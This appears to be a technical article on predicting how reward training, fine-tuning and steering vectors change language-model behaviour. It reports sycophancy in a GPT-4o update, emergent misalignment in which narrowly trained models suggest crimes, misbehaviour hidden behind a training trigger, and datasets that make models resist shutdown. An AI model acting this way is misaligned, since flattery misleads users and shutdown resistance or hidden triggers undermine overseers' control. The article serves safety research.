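KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how much the penalty counts.

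The ideal result of this training gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the original model, r(x,y) is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With several objectives, r is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where the w's are the reward weights. The formula gives the best possible model because any model's reward minus its penalty equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL between that model and the formula. KL is never negative, so no model can score higher than one that matches the formula.

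Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache, and the original model has only two answers. In 90% of cases it says yes but warns people with stomach ulcers not to take it, and in the other 10% it just says yes. A correctness score gives both answers full marks because both answer the question, so it doesn't change the odds of either. A conciseness score gives the long answer 0 and the short one 1. If β is 1 and conciseness has a weight of w, training multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^w.

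| Weight on conciseness | Answers without the warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 86% |

At a weight of 3, most answers lack the warning, although the reward didn't score warnings. The developer could add a score for including it, also with a weight of 3. That returns the short answer to 10%, but it also makes answers as long as before. A short answer with a warning would be better, but the formula can make it common only if the original model sometimes gives it, because it multiplies existing probabilities.

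A developer can also use the formula to forecast the result without any training, by drawing 10,000 answers from the original model, counting each one exp(r/β) times, and calculating what share of this total lacks the warning. The estimate gets worse for large changes, because a few rare answers then make up most of the total. The developer also has to think of checking for warnings. Gradient descent may fall short of the ideal result that the formula describes. And the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward on one kind of prompt can change the answers to another.

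### Overoptimisation

The reward can also be a poor measure of what people want. People can't judge millions of answers, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers train a language model too heavily on these predictions.

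Human judgements were too expensive for this experiment as well, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores and checked its answers with the large one. As the language model moved further from its original version, the large reward model's score first rose and then fell.

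They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, the reward training described above. The other was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of KL, the large model's score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone.

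Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula as a forecast. They chose it when they had seen only values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with n up to 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the peak's height predictable. A stronger KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance and worked much like stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

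Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL distances aren't comparable across methods. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour a lot while keeping the KL low. For example, suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to certainty, but only for one prompt in 10,000. The KL for that prompt is 13.8, but the average over all prompts is about 0.001. This is a problem for the precision argument, because a model can have a very low KL from the original and still have a dangerous new behaviour.

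Later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can usefully move a model with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence from the original model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the model further than the data supports gains nothing and risks making it worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by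 the data by only about 41%. They tested the dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

So the average effect of reward training can be quite predictable once a developer has measured a few points on the curve. But a forecast of average quality doesn't identify which answers will get worse or how. In the ibuprofen example, a judge who likes short answers might even report an improvement.

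### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

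Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because it can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter account a few days earlier, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In the ibuprofen example, changes that seem acceptable separately can have a larger combined effect than expected. Raising the weight on conciseness from 0 to 1 increases the share of answers without the warning by 13 percentage points. A developer who tests two such changes one at a time might expect 36% of answers to lack the warning when both are made, but the formula gives 45%.

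OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day.

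This is a difficult case for the measurement argument. A reward weight is easy to adjust, but here its effect depended on several other changes, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, though it measured many other things. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so someone could probably have forecast the direction of the change, though not its size.

### A reward that spread

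OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case from a few months later, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The cause was a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI rewarded the model for this style during training. The reward also happened to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

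The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of the training examples, so a habit that one model picked up from a reward could pass to the next model through its training data.

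OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding assistant. Here too, changing the prompt was the quick fix because it required no retraining.

Nobody was likely to predict goblins from the phrase "playful use of language", but a developer could have found them early by comparing the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers. OpenAI eventually traced them in roughly this way.

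### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A dataset on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others, so being able to read every training example in advance gives a developer less control than it might seem to. In the best-known case, published in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, and according to a later paper they discovered it by accident.

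Control experiments suggest that insecure code alone did not cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not occur when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested that model without the trigger would not have seen the misbehavior.

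In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Correct answers caused no misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

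Reward training had the same effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. The model also began to misbehave elsewhere, although a reward gives it far less information than 6,000 written examples. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but three quarters of the code examples had to be bad. As far as their tests could show, the damage was easy to repair. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

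Rates of misalignment vary a lot between studies. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. It also found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of their performance on the task.

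Some of this disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, trained models on harmless but unusual tastes. A common test classed 5.9% of one model's coherent answers and 4.5% of another's as misaligned, compared with the 4.0% that earlier researchers had reported after training on bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment to exclude changes that merely reflect a loss of ability, because a model that has become worse at answering questions may give harmful advice even if its character has not generally worsened.

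### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text written by all sorts of people, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Strengthening one malicious persona makes thousands of bad examples more probable at once, which may be an easier way to lower the loss than learning each bad answer separately. But the persona has other habits, which then appear in unrelated conversations.

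Their evidence comes from a direction in GPT-4o's hidden states that they call the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's hidden states produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open models. Steering a model with one of them produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web pages most closely connected with these directions included many stories about villains and domination.

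*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this. Bad examples had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to lose. Better behaviour beforehand doesn't seem to protect a model either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining had made them less misaligned were as susceptible as the others.

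Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation and attribute the spread to ordinary generalisation. If they are right, a model should misbehave most on prompts that resemble its training data. To test this, they ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its hidden states, and measured how far 822 other prompts were from that average. The trained model's answers tended to be less harmful on prompts further from the average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

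The format of the training data affected misalignment, as did its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another model trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, which is hard to explain if both had acquired the same evil persona.

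Prediction is somewhat harder than the correlation of −0.73 makes it look. The correlation comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest. It helps predict where a model will misbehave when the training data is already known to cause trouble. Both explanations may be partly right, because a persona could become stronger mainly in conversations that resemble the training data.

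### Can experts see it coming?

The first emergent misalignment was an accident, but perhaps experts could have predicted it from the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested experts on similar cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built an automated search for training sets that look ordinary but teach a model some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The search produced 6,575 sets, each with about 150 questions and answers. The examples in one set are everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model trained on them apologises repeatedly when criticised.

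Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from these datasets and chose from a list of eight behaviours. They picked one that the dataset caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, but much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown". Because 67% of the datasets caused that behaviour, giving that answer every time would also have beaten the researchers.

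The search favoured data whose effects are hard to guess, so these results don't show how well experts would predict the effects of ordinary training data. The side effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But ordinary data can also have unexpected side effects. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was found after release to have made the model less honest.

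A side effect found in one model often appears in others. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had a measurable effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tested. Among the datasets whose effects other language models had failed to predict, the share was 53%. A trial on a small model is therefore less reliable for side effects that are hard to predict, which are the ones a developer would most want it to catch.

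### Forecasts from the training data

A forecaster can also use the model's hidden states, as Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Their method uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, made by comparing a prompt that asks for a trait, such as being evil, with one that asks for its opposite. To screen a dataset, a developer compares the hidden states for its answers with those for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the difference points along a persona vector, training will probably strengthen that trait. For instance, a developer could check whether training on a set of short sample answers is likely to make the model ruder. The method depends on choosing the right traits to check, and a developer would have had no reason to make a persona vector for goblins.

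*From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses hidden states to estimate how often a behaviour will occur after training. It averages the original model's hidden states over the training data and adds the average to the model while it answers test questions. In one test, the training data gave a Qwen model a hidden preference for pandas. The method predicted that 23% of answers would show the preference, and after training 63% did, so the forecast had the right direction but was much too low. A keyword search of the data had predicted none. The method took between a tenth and a quarter of the computing time of training.

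A different team, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), ran the largest test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. For each question, forecasters estimate how likely it is that training on a certain dataset will clearly increase a certain behaviour. The team scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a case where the behaviour did increase gets a higher probability than a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read examples from the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

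Chen and colleagues did better by combining four numbers. A language model reads the dataset and provides two of them, rating how consistently the data pushes towards the behaviour in question and how strongly it pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind. The other two are how often the behaviour increased in earlier training runs and how often the model to be trained already shows it. A simple statistical formula turns these numbers into a probability. The formula scored 0.80 on models and datasets that were not used to fit it.

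The method's Brier score was 0.134. The behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always answered 22% would have scored about 0.17. The method clearly predicts better than the base rate alone, but a developer who relied on it would still be wrong fairly often. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score, 0.206, was worse than the constant forecast's.

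The benchmark measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set. This usually reduced bad answers on the multiple-choice test, but in longer simulated conversations the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hunter and colleagues looked at a wider range of traits, both good and bad. They trained three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how much 23 other traits changed. The unintended changes were typically about a quarter as large as the intended one, and some were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. They then compared several ways to forecast these changes.

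| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| The same model with a system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | up to 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |

Measurements predicted the side effects of training better than every attempt to reason them out. The best forecast requires training other models first, but the second best takes very little work. Before training an assistant to be concise, a developer can ask for concision in the system prompt and see what else changes. These changes predict the side effects of training on examples better than those of reward training, for which the correlation was 0.52. A conciseness reward may also have different side effects from a set of short sample answers. When Hunter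 and colleagues used both methods to strengthen the same traits, the side effects had a correlation of only 0.42.

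## Steering vectors and the forecasting of their side effects

A developer who wants shorter answers can also add a steering vector to the hidden states while the model writes, without changing the weights. The vector takes effect at once, and the developer can change its strength or switch it off at any time, unless someone has built it into the weights. But steering has side effects too, and Ong and colleagues tried to forecast them from the model's ordinary answers.

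### Making and adding a vector

A steering vector is usually the average difference between the hidden states for contrasting prompts. For concision, one prompt in each pair calls for a short answer and the other for a long one, and otherwise they are alike. Here is an example with two pairs and hidden states of only three numbers:

| | Short | Long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 5) | (4, 1, −4) |
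| Pair 2 | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 6) | (2, −1, −4) |
| Average | | | (3, 0, −4) |

The middle number goes up in one pair and down in the other, so it averages to zero. With enough pairs, most differences that have nothing to do with concision should cancel in this way. The average has a length of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1, v = (0.6, 0, −0.8). The steered hidden state is then

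h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. If h is (1, 2, 3) and α is 2, h′ is (2.2, 2, 1.4).

Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour and added the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. They expressed the strength as a fraction of the average hidden state's length at that layer, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as that average.

### Choosing the strength

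In theory, the intended effect of steering is easy to forecast. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a formula in which each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of a concept by the same factor. If a strength of 1 raises the share of concise answers from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, then a strength of 2 should give 50% and a strength of 3 should give 75%. The derivation assumes that every concept has its own direction in the hidden states, nearly perpendicular to the others.

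In real models, behaviour scores change roughly linearly with steering strength over a limited range. When Ong and colleagues plotted the scores against strength, a straight line usually fitted well. Using a statistical test, they detected a bend in 12–23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the bends were small.

Beyond that range, the text degrades. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering tended to make the target behaviour clearer but eventually made the answers less fluent and less responsive to the user's instruction. Overall scores were highest at moderate strengths.

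The range of moderate strengths depends on the model. The highest strength that still gave coherent text was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, made vectors that shift a model's perspective between individuals and institutions. With the same coefficient of −4, 17 of 40 answers from Llama-3.1-8B degenerated, and none from Qwen3-8B did. Developers mostly find a usable strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), and must repeat the search for each new model.

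### When steering works backwards

Even at a sensible strength, a vector that works on average can fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 40 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. It measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the logit of the answer that didn't. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite effect on almost half of the questions.

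Part of the problem was how the answers were labelled. Tan and colleagues labelled the answer that showed the behaviour "A" as often as "B", but steering towards it still worked better under one label than the other. Which label worked better depended on the behaviour. A developer therefore can't fix this by balancing the labels.

The vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They carried over best between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly. This is awkward for developers, who often use steering to get behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

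Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts from which they made the vectors. All seven worked on average, but about a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. (A move in the wrong direction makes the desired answer less likely, but doesn't necessarily change which answer the model picks.)

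A developer can use the differences that make up the vector to partly predict which behaviours will be unreliable to steer. Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two directions. It is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the example above, the two differences have a cosine similarity of 23/(5.74 × 4.58), or about 0.87. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours whose differences were closer in direction to their average had stronger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way.

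More examples would probably not have helped much, because vectors made from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. But these experiments used multiple-choice questions and a single model from 2023, Llama 2, so the figure of one third may not apply to longer answers or newer models.

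### Forecasting whether a vector will work

The choice of layer also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) forecasts the best layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives the token that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Billa measures the share of prompts for which this token is correct, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

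Billa calculated this share for 24 kinds of question with two possible answers, in five models. The highest share at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the answers, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91. For questions about continents, the share reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For questions about odd and even numbers, the share stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

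The forecasts carried over between models. Shares measured on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights predicted the effects of steering in the Llama model with a rank correlation of 0.85, so a developer could screen ideas on a small model with less compute. However, the method needs a single correct token, which a trait like concision doesn't have. It also depends on comparing similar questions. When Billa compared five less uniform kinds of question, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

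Billa also steered prompts whose answer was "London" towards "Paris". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect, but steering at the layer the method recommended changed the answers. A vector might similarly change "Paris Saint-Germain" to "Inter Miami", but it might also do so for players other than the intended one.

### Broad traits and exact words

Xu and colleagues showed in a test that averaged vectors work much better for broad targets like concision than for exact words. One of the broad targets they tested was more redundant text, which is nearly the opposite of concision. The narrower version of that target was to follow each statement with a paraphrase, and the narrowest was to include the characters "(i.e.,".

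Steering can work better than prompting for broad targets. Steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B scored 3.16 out of 4 for how clearly answers expressed broad personality traits, compared with 2.57 for an instruction.

Steering harder made the answers less fluent, and the exact words required often still didn't appear. The words were probably missing because steering adds the same vector at every token, while a particular word has to appear once, in the right place. Vectors trained on examples did better than averaged ones, scoring 1.72 overall for the narrowest targets in Gemma-2-9B, but they still did much worse than prompts.

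### The side effects of steering 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues steered and measured 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, citing sources, adding examples and giving minimal answers, which is close to concision.

The researchers used 96 prompts of six kinds, such as coding problems, vague requests and messages from upset customers. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths. This produced 1,920 answers per steered behaviour in each model, and about 128,000 answers in total for each of the three models. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

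Suppose the average expertise score is 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6 at the five strengths of a concision vector. A line through these points falls by 0.4 over the whole range, so the effect of concision on expertise is −0.4. Ong and colleagues put these effects in a table they call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

In each model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and Ong and colleagues used only these to study side effects. They counted an effect only if it was consistent enough across prompts that it was unlikely to be chance. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so disturbing the hidden states in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

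Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20–0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 and the score for initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 0.90.

Some behaviours almost exclude each other by definition, as a minimal answer excludes unrequested suggestions, but this kind of overlap doesn't explain the side effects in the matrix. Ong and colleagues checked pairs of behaviours that hardly ever occur together in unsteered answers. These pairs made up 12–17% of the side effects and about the same share of all pairs. Other side effects are harder to guess. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised initiative by 1.09, the largest side effect in that model.

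A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Each vector has one number for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each behaviour has one for how much it changes when the model elaborates. Multiplying the two estimates the vector's effect on that behaviour, so about a hundred numbers can approximate thousands of entries. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't just length.

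This supports the measurement argument, since a developer could learn much about a new vector from how elaborate it makes the answers. But roughly half of the individual side effects changed little when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from the matrix. In the two Gemma models, these included much of the effect on safety behaviours. Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for such effects, reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely changes others.

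### Why comparing vectors isn't enough

Earlier researchers tried to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. For example, if the vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty point in similar directions, steering towards one trait should strengthen the other.

The direction of a side effect can depend on which of two behaviours the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other.

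Neither cosine similarity nor any other symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair. A symmetric measure gives the same value for A and B in either order, so it makes the same forecast for both effects and must be wrong about one.

Even with this limit, a symmetric measure could predict about 87–91% of the signs correctly, if it got one effect right in every pair with opposite signs and both effects right in all the others. Cosine similarity does much worse as a general guide. On behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version varied between models, and a developer could identify it only by measuring the side effects.

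### A forecast from unsteered answers

The method that Ong and colleagues propose treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It has four steps.

1. Collect one or two thousand ordinary answers from the model and score them on all 67 behaviours. Record the hidden states at the layer where the vector will go in and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour j, fit a probe r_j to the later hidden states. A probe is a list of weights, and the weighted sum of a hidden state's entries estimates the behaviour's score.
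3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, multiply the steering vector v_i by W, multiply the result by r_j entry by entry, and add up the products. In symbols, the forecast is (W v_i) · r_j.

W estimates what the vector will have become a few layers later, and the probe estimates what that change does to the score.

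An example based on the pair from Gemma-3-4B shows why the order matters. The numbers are invented, and each hidden state has only two entries. Let the vector for admitting uncertainty be (1, 0) and the vector for thoroughness be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, which suggests that each strengthens the other. Suppose W turns (x, y) into (0.9x + 0.3y, −0.5x + 0.8y), and the probes are (1, 0) for admitting uncertainty and (0.2, 1) for thoroughness.

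| Steered behaviour | v | W v | Measured behaviour | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | (1, 0) | (0.9, −0.5) | Thoroughness | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.32 |
| Thoroughness | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.78, 0.34) | Admitting uncertainty | 0.78 × 1 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.78 |

The forecasts now have opposite signs, as the real effects do. The method also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector of their own, because one can train a probe for any behaviour the model sometimes shows.

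### How good the forecast is

Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to fit it. They excluded 21 to 30 of the 67 targets, depending on the model, because the probes for those targets didn't detect them well in ordinary answers. The table compares the forecast's ranking of the remaining targets with other methods' rankings, across three models and two kinds of test.

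| Method | What it requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors for both behaviours | 0.14–0.28 |
| The forecast (W v_i) · r_j | Unsteered answers | 0.27–0.39 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Measured side effects of other vectors | 0.13–0.26 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour | Measured side effects of other behaviours | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by noise | | 0.79–0.91 |

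The forecast is better than cosine similarity but far below the limit. With all 67 behaviours included, its correlations fall to 0.16–0.30.

The new method's most useful result is that it got 68–78% of directions right in the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, clearly more than guessing would. Cosine similarity got 66–75% right in its own top tenth, and the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. The stronger arguments for the new method are therefore its better rankings and wider coverage.

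The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. A developer who has already measured other vectors can find more of them by ignoring the new vector and picking the behaviours that usually change most, because some behaviours change a lot under almost any steering. On average, 2.1–2.7 of five behaviours picked this way were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 1.3–1.7 of five picked using the forecast. A developer could sensibly use past averages to decide what to test, and the forecast to guess which way each behaviour will move.

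The predicted sizes aren't calibrated either, so the −0.32 in the example doesn't mean that thoroughness will fall by 0.32 points. The method is somewhat better at comparing whole vectors. In two of the three models, the length of W v predicted which vectors would cause the most change overall, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.65. The correlations were about 0.6 after allowing for differences in strength.

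Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced W v with the actual change that steering caused in the hidden states, the correlations hardly improved. When they fitted the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors, the correlations for new vectors rose to 0.65–0.70. Probes fitted to ordinary answers therefore miss much of the information about side effects that the hidden states contain. Extracting that information currently requires thousands of steered answers, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

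All these figures also depend on a language model's judgement of behaviours such as empathy and initiative. A second model largely agreed with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the researcher's ranking agreed well with the model's for only four of them.

### Steering a single feature

According to the precision argument, the side effects of a more specific vector should be easier to predict. Duan studied vectors of this kind, each taken from a single feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a hidden state into a few active features, drawn from a list of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, which a developer can use as a steering vector.

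Even these vectors usually disturbed other features, and the same vector could push the output in different directions in different contexts. Duan forecast both problems with some success. In the four models, the forecasts had rank correlations of 0.38–0.63 with the number of other features that a vector disturbed. These correlations can't be compared directly with Ong and colleagues' figures, because Duan counted changes inside the model, while Ong and colleagues scored its answers.

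To test whether such forecasts are useful, Duan used them to rank features that had not been used in fitting them, then compared the top- and bottom-ranked features on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked features disturbed other features about a quarter less than the bottom-ranked ones did for the same effect on the output, but their effects were no more consistent. In Pythia-70M, the top-ranked features had more consistent effects but did not clearly disturb other features less. GPT-2-small was the only model where they did better on both measures. The groups were small, with 25 to 32 features each.

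### Steering with less collateral change

Instead of forecasting side effects, a developer can try to reduce them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the observation that some changes to a hidden state do more harm than others. If h is the hidden state before steering and x the one after, they define the collateral damage as

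(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is a matrix calculated from the model's hidden states on ordinary text. It penalizes changes more in directions the model uses heavily than in those it seldom uses.

COAST keeps the hidden state's length fixed and requires a certain amount of the steering direction in the result. Since the length can't grow, adding more of that direction means reducing the rest of the state. Slerp, a simpler method, shrinks everything else in proportion, while COAST searches for the combination that does the least damage.

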